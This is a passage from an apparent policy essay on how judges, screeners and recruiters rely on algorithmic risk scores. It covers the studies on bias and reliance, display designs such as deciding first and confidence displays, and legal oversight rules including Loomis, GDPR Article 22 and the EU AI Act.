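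Some of the disparity came from counting the same facts twice. Suppose the formula already adds risk for each prior conviction, and a participant who sees the score then adds another point per conviction. If black defendants average six convictions and white defendants four, the participant's predictions will exceed the score by an average of 6 points for black defendants and 4 for white defendants, even if the participant doesn't consider race. Green and Chen found signs of this. Once they accounted for age, offence and criminal record, a defendant's race had no significant link with departures from the score. Race still had a direct link with the score's influence when the score was above the unaided prediction.

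The fairness requirement concerns people who differ *only* in a sensitive attribute. A participant who double-counts convictions would treat two such people alike and so meet the requirement. Double counting is an error of judgement whoever the defendant is, but it inflates predictions mostly for Black defendants, who as a group have longer records.

### When a score makes risk matter more

A score can also change how much weight people give to risk when they decide. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) divide a decision into estimating the risk and then balancing it against other things, such as a defendant's liberty or the purpose of a government loan scheme for people on low incomes. Defenders of risk scores usually assume that a score improves the estimate without affecting the balancing.

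This assumption is hard to test, because asking people to estimate a risk before they decide would draw their attention to risk. Green and Chen therefore split 2,140 lay people into two groups. About three-quarters made yes-or-no decisions about defendants or applicants for home improvement loans, and the rest estimated the risk for the same defendants and applicants. Some people in each group saw the risk score. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant, made with or without the score, as a measure of the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

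People who saw the score made different decisions from those who did not, even at the same level of perceived risk, so the score changed how people weighed risk as well as how they estimated it. In bail cases, those who saw the score reacted more strongly to differences in risk. In loan cases, they were less willing to lend at every level of risk. Green and Chen simulated decisions with and without this change in weighting, keeping the score's effect on the estimates in both. The change in weighting increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced lending by 8.3%.

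The racial disparity in detention can grow even if no one treats equal risks unequally. Suppose people perceive an average risk of 40% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. Without the score, each extra 10 points of perceived risk adds 10 points to the chance of detention, so the detention rates differ by 10 points. If each extra 10 points adds 15 once people see the score, the difference grows to 15 points. Every decision-maker would still meet the fairness requirement, because black and white defendants with the same perceived risk would have the same chance of detention.

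Green and Chen's method may overstate how far attitudes to risk changed in the bail cases, because it relies on average estimates. Suppose everyone detains people whose risk they put above 50%. Without the score, half the participants put one defendant's risk at 20% and half put it at 60%. For a second defendant, half say 40% and half say 80%. Each defendant is therefore detained half the time. If the score then brings everyone to the averages, 40% and 60%, everyone releases the first defendant and detains the second. Decisions follow average perceived risk much more closely, although nobody's rule has changed. Any resulting disparity would be real, but it would come from closer agreement about the risk. This explanation works less well for the loans, where people became more cautious even about safe applicants.

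The 8.3% fall in lending is a change in policy that nobody chose, rather than a racial disparity. If a government set up the scheme to help people whom banks turn away, its officials could reduce that help just by consulting an accurate score.

### Judges, screeners and recruiters

Professionals also seem to use risk scores in biased ways. In an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, which Green and Chen describe in their 2021 paper, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. The assessment may have changed the judges' estimates of the risk or the weight they gave to it. Green and Chen point out that the experiment can't show which, because it recorded only decisions.

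Real bail decisions in Kentucky suggest a similar problem with race. According to McKay, the scoring system that Kentucky introduced in March 2011 labelled defendants low risk if they had 0 to 5 points, moderate if they had 6 to 13 and high if they had 14 to 24. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* describes a 2019 study, apparently Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, of how judges used these labels. The study found that judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation to release a moderate-risk defendant if he was black, and that they tended to read "moderate" as "low" when the defendant was white.

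The moderate band covers a wide range of scores, so a fair comparison has to match defendants by score as well as by label. Even then, unequal override rates do not show that the recommendations widened the racial gap. Suppose that judges released 30% of moderate-risk black defendants and 40% of moderate-risk white defendants without money bail before the score recommended it for all of them. If those rates then rise to 50% and 60%, judges are overriding 50% of the recommendations for black defendants and 40% of those for white defendants, but the gap in release rates is still 10 percentage points. This could help to explain why Stevenson's study of Kentucky, as Green and Chen report in *Disparate Interactions*, found that risk scores had no effect on racial disparities there.

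Cheng and colleagues found that screeners' decisions at a child-welfare hotline were less racially unequal than decisions based on the algorithm's scores alone would have been, so the screeners' discretion seems to have helped.

This is compatible with the evidence from courts because the comparisons are different. Suppose the gap between two groups is 6 points when people decide alone, 15 points when a county follows the score automatically, and 9 points when people decide with the score. A researcher who compares people with and without the score will correctly report that it widened the gap by 3 points. A researcher who compares people using the score with the score alone will also correctly report that human discretion narrowed the gap by 6 points. A county needs the first comparison to decide whether to buy a score and the second to decide whether to automate its decisions.

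Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared all three. They examined 58,765 searches for job candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could check the list or skip it before searching the database. The measure is the rate at which women with available CVs were selected, divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity:

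| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| The AI's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, contacts from their own searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together produced the fairest lists. But recruiters chose which lists to check, and the vacancies they checked may already have been different. The AI's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for those vacancies and 0.699 for all vacancies, so the ratio must have been roughly 0.68 for the ones recruiters skipped. This difference of about 0.03 existed before recruiters checked any lists, and could account for much of the 0.041 difference between 0.813 and 0.854.

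Recruiters corrected part of the gender imbalance in the AI's lists, raising the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791 in the same vacancies, even though Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for variety, perhaps without realising it. These ratios alone don't prove discrimination, because they compare women and men across the whole database, whatever their occupations. If most vacancies were for electricians, a fair recruiter would contact more men.

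The contacts from the AI's list were still less balanced than those of recruiters who never looked at it, so people can correct some of a system's bias while absorbing the rest. This fits work by Wilson and colleagues (2025), which Kaya and Bogers cite as evidence that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions.

The settings also differ in what people could see. Green and Chen told participants each defendant's race, and a judge at a hearing sees the defendant, while the Danish recruiters had to infer gender if they considered it. Hiding a sensitive attribute makes a directly biased response harder, but it does not prevent double counting or remove bias from the score.

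### Why equal use can be the wrong test

The usual tests for bias count it as bias when a judge corrects a score that overstates one group's risk, because the correction makes her respond to the score differently for each group. Suppose the score is 50% for one defendant from each group, and the judge knows it is 10 percentage points too high for the first. The corrected scores are 40% and 50%. If she would have estimated 30% for both defendants without the score, and she averages that estimate with the corrected score, she reaches 35% and 40%. The original score was 20 points above her own estimate in both cases, but she moved 5 points towards it for the first defendant and 10 for the second, so its influence was 0.25 and 0.50. She fails the test for equal influence even though the difference comes entirely from correcting a known error in the score.

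She also fails a test that requires her predictions to differ from the score by the same amount for both groups. Her predictions are 15 points below the score for the first group and 10 points below it for the second. The clerk who copies every score passes both tests.

Calibrated reliance and a rule of equal use still conflict if the score is right on average for both groups but less precise for one. Suppose the score's error variance is 0.02 for a large group and 0.06 for a small one that contributed few records, while the judge's own error variance is 0.04 for both, and her errors are independent of the score's. By the formula for combining forecasts, the best weight on the score is 0.67 for the large group and 0.40 for the small one. If her unaided estimate is 30% and the score is 50%, she should move to about 43% for someone in the large group and 38% for someone in the small group.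 A rule of equal use would require the same weight for both groups, so her reliance would be miscalibrated for at least one of them.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved a related result. They assumed that when a person uses an algorithm, the average error for each kind of case lies somewhere between the person's own and the algorithm's. One of their examples, with two equally common kinds of case that could be two groups of people, has these losses (lower is better):

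| | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Person with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Group 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The person using the algorithm predicts better than either does alone, which meets the strong form of the accuracy requirement. The errors also become almost equal between the groups, but the error for Group 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues show that some group must lose whenever the combination beats both. To beat the algorithm on average, the person has to improve on it for at least one group, which is possible only where she was already the better predictor. Any weight she gives the algorithm for that group makes her predictions worse. She could protect Group 2 by ignoring the algorithm for its members, but then she would be using it differently for the two groups.

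It would be possible to repair the test by measuring departures from the corrected figure:

adjusted departure = prediction − (score − known overstatement for the group)

If the judge adopts the corrected figures, 40% and 50%, her adjusted departures are zero for both groups, while the clerk's are 10 points for the first group and zero for the second. However, it is hard to know how much a score overstates risk. Participants in Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* could not tell how fair the score was. Their fairness ratings were unrelated to the difference in its false positive rates for black and white defendants among the cases they saw. Each participant saw only 25 cases, so they had little chance of working it out.

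A judge who is biased against a group can excuse her harsher predictions by saying that they correct a score that understates the group's risk, and they will look like the predictions of a judge who has evidence for this. Green and Chen considered whether participants had raised their predictions for black defendants because police arrest black people more readily, which would make a new arrest more likely whatever the defendant did. They thought this improbable, because no participant mentioned it when describing a strategy. Virginia's judges were lenient to young defendants with high scores, and they too may have had either a good reason or a mistaken belief.

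### Fixing the score

The most obvious reply is that developers should remove the bias themselves, because they have far more records than any judge. This also prevents different judges from applying different corrections.

A common objection is that a fairer score predicts less accurately. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that a fairer score may be no worse at predicting crime and still look less accurate, because checking predictions against arrests favours a score that reproduces any bias in policing. They argue that this is true of COMPAS, but the argument is weaker for predictions of missed court dates.

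Changing the score can also have unexpected effects because a person still interprets it. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, studied a user who believes that two groups differ more than they really do. They compared a score that ignores group membership with one that takes it into account. Suppose the real rates are 31% and 29%, but the user believes they are 35% and 25%:

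| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind score, followed automatically | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Group-aware score, followed automatically | 31% | 29% | 2 |
| User alone | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| User with the group-blind score | 35% | 25% | 10 |
| User with the group-aware score | 32% | 28% | 4 |

If the county follows the score automatically, the blind version gives the smaller gap. If a biased user makes the decision, the aware version does. A blind score of 30% matches the average of the user's two beliefs, so it gives him no reason to change either. The aware score contradicts him about each group, and he moves most of the way toward it. In the model, the remaining gap is

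gap = (1 − *w*) × believed gap + *w* × real gap

where *w* is the weight that the user gives to the data behind the score. It rises with the number of past cases and with his uncertainty about his own beliefs. Here it is 0.75, which would be about right for a user who thinks his beliefs could typically be off by 5 points and a score based on about 250 past cases from each group. The gap is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points.

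The result depends on the kind of bias. A user who underestimates a real difference would make more unequal predictions with the aware score than with the blind one. The result also depends on the assumption that the user updates his beliefs as a statistician would. If he is harsh toward a group because he dislikes its members, accurate information about their risk may not change his decisions.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea by asking people to estimate how test-takers had done in mathematics, given their age, gender and education. Participants also saw the average result of similar test-takers, either for men and women together or separately by gender. Women had done better, but people who saw the combined average predicted that men had. With separate averages, the difference between their predictions for women and men was indistinguishable from zero. These results were preliminary,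 and the cause differed slightly from the one in the model. People misunderstood how age and education relate to mathematical ability among women and among men, but they did not rate women below men with similar profiles.

The experiment still suggests that a county may not reduce disparity by leaving race out of its score. Leaving it out keeps the formula from using race directly but doesn't change the judge's beliefs about race. A score that includes race would be more informative to a judge with exaggerated beliefs, but it would give different figures to people who differ only in race. That may be unlawful, and many people would find it wrong even if the figures were accurate.

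Developers also need to tell users what they have changed. If a score overstates one group's risk by 10 points, a judge may already be subtracting 10 points to correct for it. Once the developers fix the score, her predictions for that group will be 10 points too low until she stops.

### Allowing only documented corrections

If nobody can fix the score soon, a county could publish an approved correction and forbid any other adjustment by group. A judge could then lower the score by 10 points for the group whose risk it overstates, but could not raise scores for another group because she thinks they understate its risk. She could still override the score because of a fact about the individual.

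Documenting a correction takes many cases. Suppose the score gives people a 40% risk, but the county suspects that the true rate for one group is 30%. To have an 80% chance of confirming this at the usual 5% significance level, the county would need outcomes for about 180 members of that group with that score. In a county with 2,000 cases a year, if the group accounts for one case in ten and one in six of its members receives that score, there would be about 33 such people a year. If judges release 24 of them, collecting enough outcomes will take seven or eight years. The county could pool its records with those of other counties if the score errs in the same way in all of them.

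During those years, the rule requires judges to use a score that many of them may correctly believe is unfair. The approved correction would also require judges to treat people differently by race, openly and in every case, which would raise the same legal and moral objections as a score that includes race.

### Judging the final decisions

The remaining reply is to measure what happens to each group instead of testing how people use the score. This measures what people experience, and it would also detect the changes in Green and Chen's 2021 study. A test for disparate interaction would miss those changes because nobody in the study treated equal risks unequally.

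But a county then has to decide which differences are acceptable. In the earlier table, 50 of 100 people in Group A faced bail, compared with 20 in Group B, although the score was perfectly calibrated. The judge could make the rates equal by releasing 30 more people in Group A with a 50% risk, about 15 of whom would miss court. Or she could set bail for 30 more people in Group B with a 10% risk, about 27 of whom would have come to court without it. A county might reasonably accept the first option if it thought that Group A's higher risk resulted from past injustice, but the second seems hard to defend.

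Equal results can also hide two errors that cancel out. If a score overstates one group's risk and the current judges are lenient to that group, the groups may be jailed at the same rate. When those judges retire, their successors will be using a score whose bias nobody has noticed.

Final decisions are therefore the right place to look for harm, but they don't reliably show what caused it. A randomised trial like Dane County's can help find both the harm and its cause. The county can compare the gap between groups in cases where the judge saw the score with the gap in cases where she didn't. If the gap is wider with the score, the county can check whether the score is wrong about one group, whether the judge uses it differently for that group, or whether she now gives risk more weight for everyone.

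## Changing how the score is presented and used

An agency that uses a risk score has to decide how to present it to staff. Some choices lead staff to follow the score more often, and others help them notice when it is wrong, but few clearly do both.

### Whether to show the score in every case

A score can change what a judge fears as well as what she believes. As Albright suggested of judges in Kentucky, she may follow a recommendation to avoid blame for a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, modelled the effect of this fear. Let *J* be the harm of jailing someone who would have come to court, and *R* the harm of releasing someone who misses it. A judge who cares only about these harms sets bail when the risk is above

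*J* / (*J* + *R*)

If *J* is 2 and *R* is 3, her threshold is 40%. When the score recommends bail, a mistaken release also costs her some blame, *B*, and her threshold falls to

*J* / (*J* + *R* + *B*)

With *B* at 5, her threshold for setting bail falls to 20%. She would then set bail for a man whose risk she puts at 30% after taking the score into account, although the expected harm in his case is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 from bail and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from release. Training her to understand the score would not help, because she already understands it.

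One remedy is to recommend bail less often. Another is to show the probability without a recommended action, since the recommendation adds fear of blame but no new information about the risk. The agency could also withhold scores in the middle of the range, which are the least useful for choosing the right decision. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the formula each have one piece of evidence, a number between 0 and 1, and the true risk is the average of the two. Both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If blame makes a mistaken release twice as bad for the judge, hiding the scores between about 40% and 60%, which is two cases in five, removes just over half of the harm that the fear causes. If judges had no such fear, hiding those scores would only make decisions worse.

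This is theory, and it assumes that nobody blames a judge for a mistake when the score is missing. An agency might do better to reduce the blame itself, for example by reviewing a random sample of all decisions instead of only the overrides that went wrong.

Withholding recommendations may also help people who have no fear of blame, by making them use their own knowledge. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this with 1,083 people in a hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job an applicant wanted, while the algorithm's recommendations were based only on the applicant's personality type, from A to E. Every engineer was a good hire, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. One algorithm gave the most accurate recommendation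 for each personality type. Another was designed to give the best recommendations for applicants other than engineers, on the assumption that people would hire engineers anyway. Two further versions withheld the recommendation for types B and C.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
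| The same, withheld for two types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Most accurate for non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, withheld for two types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

People given the most accurate recommendations did no better than the 76% they would have got right by copying them. Copying the version for non-engineers would have got no more than 76% right, but that version helped people more because it gave advice where they needed it. Withholding some recommendations added 2.6 points to the ordinary version and nothing to the version for non-engineers, so the larger gain came from choosing which cases the advice should fit.

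A court could try the same thing by fitting its formula to the kinds of cases that judges find hard. But a judge who copied such a score would do worse than one who copied an ordinary score. The participants had a chart of all the applicants and knew for certain that engineers were good hires. A judge has that kind of certainty only in the rare "broken leg" cases.

### When to show it

If a judge sees the score first, she may look for reasons to agree with it. An agency can make her think about the case before she accepts the score, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions, in which people had to decide before seeing an AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. People in these groups accepted wrong advice less often than people who simply saw the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the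 designs that reduced over-reliance most.

In their review of 22 papers, Raees and Papangelis also class cognitive forcing as helpful, along with newer designs that offer a second opinion. Results for interventions in general were mixed, with seven papers reporting better reliance, five worse and six no clear effect.

Fewer accepted errors can still mean worse decisions. Return to the 100 defendants about whom a judge alone is right 65 times and the score 75 times. They disagree about 30 people, and the score is right about 20 of those. Suppose that deciding first makes the judge more attached to her own answer, without helping her choose when to keep it:

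| | Score shown first | Judge decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the score | 90% | 60% |
| Right answers that she gives up for wrong ones | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong answers that she gives up for right ones | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Final predictions that are right | 74 | 71 |

An experimenter who counted only the accepted errors would report that over-reliance had fallen by a third, even though the judge had become less accurate. This could really happen, since predicting first did not seem to help people choose better in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis.

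Deciding first also records the judge's own prediction, which the agency needs in order to measure her reliance on the score, and it was associated with the smallest racial disparities in the 2019 experiment. The main drawback is the effort it takes. According to Raees and Papangelis, people weigh the effort of checking advice against the value of a right answer, so judges who must fill in a form for every minor case may soon answer carelessly.

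### Showing how sure the score is

A bare recommendation gives no clue about when to doubt it. A statement of confidence can, if its resolution is good. Li and Steyvers tested how much this matters by showing 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asking which colour was the most common. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their minds. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AIs:

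| AI's accuracy | Resolution of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI in the last row was wrong almost half the time, but it helped people more than most of the more accurate AIs did, because people could tell from its confidence when to ignore it. An agency that chooses between scores on accuracy alone could therefore pick a less useful one.

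Courts should expect a much smaller gain than 11 points. The invented score of 10% and 50% allows a resolution of only 0.74, which is close to the second row. Participants also learned the right answer after every animation, so they could work out what the AI's confidence meant. A probability already expresses this kind of confidence, but a court could add the number of past cases the figure is based on. Raees and Papangelis include displaying an AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance.

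### When a calibrated figure is not enough

A perfectly calibrated probability can still mislead a sensible judge, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved. An invented example with 200 defendants shows how:

| | Judge not worried | Judge worried | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 40% | 24 of 80 miss court (30%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 100 |
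| Score of 60% | 10 of 20 (50%) | 50 of 80 (63%) | 60 of 100 |

The score is calibrated, and the judge's worry also helps predict who will miss court, since 66% of the people she worries about do, compared with 34% of the rest. But when the score is 40%, she worries because of something she heard at the hearing, while at 60% she often worries about a criminal record that the formula has already counted.

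Suppose the court wants bail set only for defendants whose risk is above 70%, and those are the defendants who score 40% and worry the judge. A sensible judge will not arrive at this rule, because she treats a higher score as a reason for more caution. If she sets bail for a defendant who worries her and scores 40%, she will also set it for one who worries her and scores 60%.

The proposed remedy is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the user's confidence. The judge would record whether she was worried, and the screen would show 80% or 63% instead of 40% or 60%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score "aligned" with its user if the true risk never falls when the score, the user's confidence or both go up. They proved that a user of a perfectly aligned score can reach the best decisions by following a sensible rule. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*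 (2026) proves that alignment can also make the best rule quicker to learn.

The first evidence came from other researchers' data on 471 Americans doing four tasks. People using the AI outperformed the AI alone only in the best-aligned task, recognising cities in photographs. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advised caution about the finding.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran their own experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, then saw an AI's probability and could change their guess. The AI was equally well calibrated in the three main groups. In one group, the researchers chose 21 cards that tended to mislead the player in the same direction as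 the AI's figure, which made alignment poor. When their first guess was not the better bet, players in this group ended up with the better bet at least 15 percentage points less often than players in the other two groups.

That comparison exaggerates what a new display could achieve, because the chosen cards also made the player's errors overlap with the AI's. The formula for combining forecasts implies that advice helps less when errors overlap. The fairer test kept the same kind of cards and used data from 302 other people to recalibrate the AI's figure to suit the players. The worst misalignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the better bet about 2 percentage points more often.

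Two points across thousands of hearings could still be worth having. But the method requires many outcomes at each level of the judge's worry, and it could bring her prejudices into the score. Suppose her worry is a good sign of risk for white defendants but reflects only prejudice for black defendants. A figure fitted to both groups together would then be too high for every black defendant who worries her.

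### Explaining the score

There is little evidence that explanations reveal when a score rests on bad reasons, as they are meant to. Neither the 2019 experiment nor Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found a clear benefit from them. Raees and Papangelis classify the two common kinds, explanations by example and lists of important features, as having no effect on appropriate reliance, and report that explanations have often increased over-reliance. They also note that an explanation can be wrong when the prediction is right, and vice versa.

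Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if it lets a person verify the answer. A person can verify a proposed route through a maze by following it, but no explanation, however clear, lets anyone verify that a defendant will miss court.

A judge can check the inputs, though, and disregard the points for a missed court date if the defendant had a good excuse. So a list of inputs is worth printing even if it doesn't improve average accuracy, because it lets people correct this kind of error.

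### Training and informing users

Training can aim to calibrate people's confidence in their own answers. *"Are You Really Sure?"* (Ma et al., 2024) tried three exercises: thinking of reasons one's answer might be wrong, treating it as a bet, and comparing one's past confidence with one's results. The paper reports that better-calibrated self-confidence improved people's performance with an AI and made their reliance more rational in some respects.

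Suppose the judge who is right 65% of the time feels 80% sure of every prediction. She knows that the score is right 75% of the time, so she always uses her own answer and gets 65 of 100 cases right. After the exercise she feels 65% sure of every prediction, so she always follows the score and gets 75 right. Her self-assessment and her accuracy have both improved, but she is no better at spotting the 25 cases the score gets wrong. The exercise would have to make her less sure of her wrong predictions in particular to help her do that.

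The effect of an exercise may also fade once people start using the score. Colombatto and colleagues found that AI advice by itself raised people's self-confidence, so an agency could repeat the exercise every few months with closed cases.

Users also need to know what the score leaves out. In the hiring game, every screen with a recommendation reminded participants that the algorithm used only the personality type, while they also knew the job. McLaughlin and Spiess found that participants frequently overrode the recommendation for engineers, and were right to. Every group saw the reminder, so the experiment can't show how much it helped, but such a reminder is easy to add. A bail printout could note that the formula doesn't consider the defendant's housing, treatment or immigration status.

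### Copying the score or catching its errors

The options affect the requirements differently:

| Change | Accuracy | Self-assessment | Calibrated reliance | Freedom from bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold mid-range scores | better only if blame or poor advice distorts decisions | untested | may remove a distortion | untested |
| Fit advice to hard cases | +5 points over ordinary advice | untested | people overrode it in suitable cases | untested |
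| Decide first | small gain in 2019 | easier to measure | less over-reliance | smallest disparities in 2019 |
| Show informative confidence | up to +11 points | untested | better | untested |
| Explain the score | no overall gain | can raise confidence without insight | mixed | disparities remained in 2019 |
| Self-confidence exercises | better | better | better in some respects | untested |

Some of these gains could come entirely from judges copying the score. Whether that matters depends on how often the score fails. Suppose judges in one county copy the score and get 75 of 100 cases right. Judges in another county think about each case, override the score a little too often and get 73 right. A fault in the data then makes the score wrong in 20 cases where it used to be right. The first county's judges now get 55 right, while the second county's get 63 if they notice half of the new errors.

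The second county does better only if such faults are present more than a fifth of the time. At exactly a fifth, the two counties are equal (75 − 20 × 0.2 = 73 − 10 × 0.2 = 71). A county that checks its data every month should find faults early enough to stay well below that share, and could then accept more copying. A county that can't check its data needs judges who can catch errors, as the screeners in Allegheny County partly did.

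### A choice for one court system

Suppose a state has 60 bail judges and 10,000 first appearances a year. The judges hear from lawyers on both sides. They now see a score from 1 to 6 with a recommended action, and they must explain every override in writing.

These judges often have information that the formula doesn't use, so the state has a reason to help them override the score well. It could ask each judge to write down a risk estimate before showing her the probability, the number of past cases behind it and the list of inputs. It could also stop recommending an action, and replace the written explanations with reviews of a random sample of all decisions. It should not yet adjust the probability according to how worried each judge is, because it has no record of what judges thought before they saw the score.

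Before changing anything, the state should collect a year of decisions and outcomes under the present system. It can't collect first estimates that year, since asking for them is part of the change. It should also give every judge 40 closed files, 8 of them with a score based on a visible mistake, such as counting another person's conviction. It can then count how many of the 8 false scores each judge rejects and how many of the other 32. Both counts are needed because a judge who rejected every score would catch all 8 mistakes without distinguishing them from the other scores.

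The state should then choose 30 judges at random to use the new display while the other 30 keep the old one, and repeat the test with new files after a year. It should compare:

- *Errors in real cases*, using the method from Dane County.
- *Accuracy in disagreements*, among released defendants, for judges who write down a first estimate.
- *False scores rejected and sound scores rejected*, before and after.
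- *Bail rates by race*, overall and among defendants with the same score.

If the new display prevents 30 errors per 1,000 cases, as in the earlier invented trial, the state needs about 8,700 cases in each half for the first comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That would take almost two years, and longer if some judges are much stricter than others. The state would get an answer sooner from the closed files. The 30 judges in each half would together see 240 false scores, roughly enough to detect a rise from 40% to 55% in the share they reject.

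If judges reject more false scores and make no more errors in real cases, the state should keep the new display. If they reject more false scores but make more errors overall, they are probably overriding sound scores too, and the state should tell them how often their overrides turn out to be right. If nothing improves, it should stop asking for first estimates, which take up time in hearings that may last only a few minutes.

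## Legal duties of oversight and who answers for failure

Courts and legislators have turned parts of the three requirements into law. Under some rules, a person must remain in charge of the decision or use her discretion, and one rule requires suppliers to help her stay aware of automation bias. Few of these rules require anyone to check whether she can do these things.

### The Loomis sentence

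Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the crime's seriousness, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

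Loomis appealed. He argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, that he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the score improperly took gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether the score compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge had other, independent reasons for it. The judge had also said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

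The justices ruled that in later cases courts must attach warnings about the tool's "limitations and cautions" to COMPAS scores, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). Judges can't use a score to determine how severe a sentence is, and should explain that it is only one factor among many, as MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported. They may use it to divert people from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and set the terms of probation, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, added that a judge who considers a score must put a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

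Warnings may not change much. The judge who sentenced Loomis had a report warning that the scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether to imprison someone, but he still cited them when he ruled out probation. The justices treated this as a judgement about whether Loomis could live safely under supervision, which is a permitted use. But someone who can't have probation will usually go to prison, so this use can be hard to separate from the forbidden one of deciding whether to imprison someone.

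A general warning also does little to calibrate a judge's reliance on the score. It gives her a reason to trust the score less but doesn't help her identify the cases it gets wrong. If the score predicts better than she does, following it less often without choosing the cases well will make her less accurate.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green argues that the ruling is contradictory. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. This is a strong objection to upholding a sentence on the ground that the score made no difference. It is weaker against the ruling as a whole, because a judge who uses a score to divert someone from prison is letting it affect the outcome. The justices seem to have wanted scores to influence decisions without determining them, but they left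 judges to work out how much influence is too much.

### Decisions "based solely" on a computer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When an exception allows such a decision, the person affected has safeguards, which often include a right to ask for human intervention.

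If the rule is read literally, a bank could avoid it by employing someone to approve whatever the computer recommends and claiming that a person made the decision. Green warns that the rule may even encourage this. European regulators have tried to prevent it by advising that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and under the British regulator's guidance, rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement.

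The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. It asked whether the score was decisive for the lender's decision, even if an employee could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that an organisation could follow all the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

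This approach can conflict with the accuracy requirement. A loan officer who knows nothing that the formula leaves out would predict best by always adopting its figure, but that would make the score decisive. The conflict may be acceptable, since Article 22 protects both the accuracy of a decision and applicants' ability to challenge it. The bank could admit that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards, which would be more honest than asking the officer to disagree occasionally.

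Frequent agreement with an algorithm is poor evidence that a decision is really automated, although some guidance treats it as a sign of this. The person may have reached the same answer before seeing the score. Rewarding overrides is also risky, since a high override rate doesn't show that the overrides are good.

### The duty concerning automation bias

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for providers, which develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. These rules apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, credit scoring and criminal proceedings. The Act would cover a simple point table like the PSA only if the table met its definition of AI.

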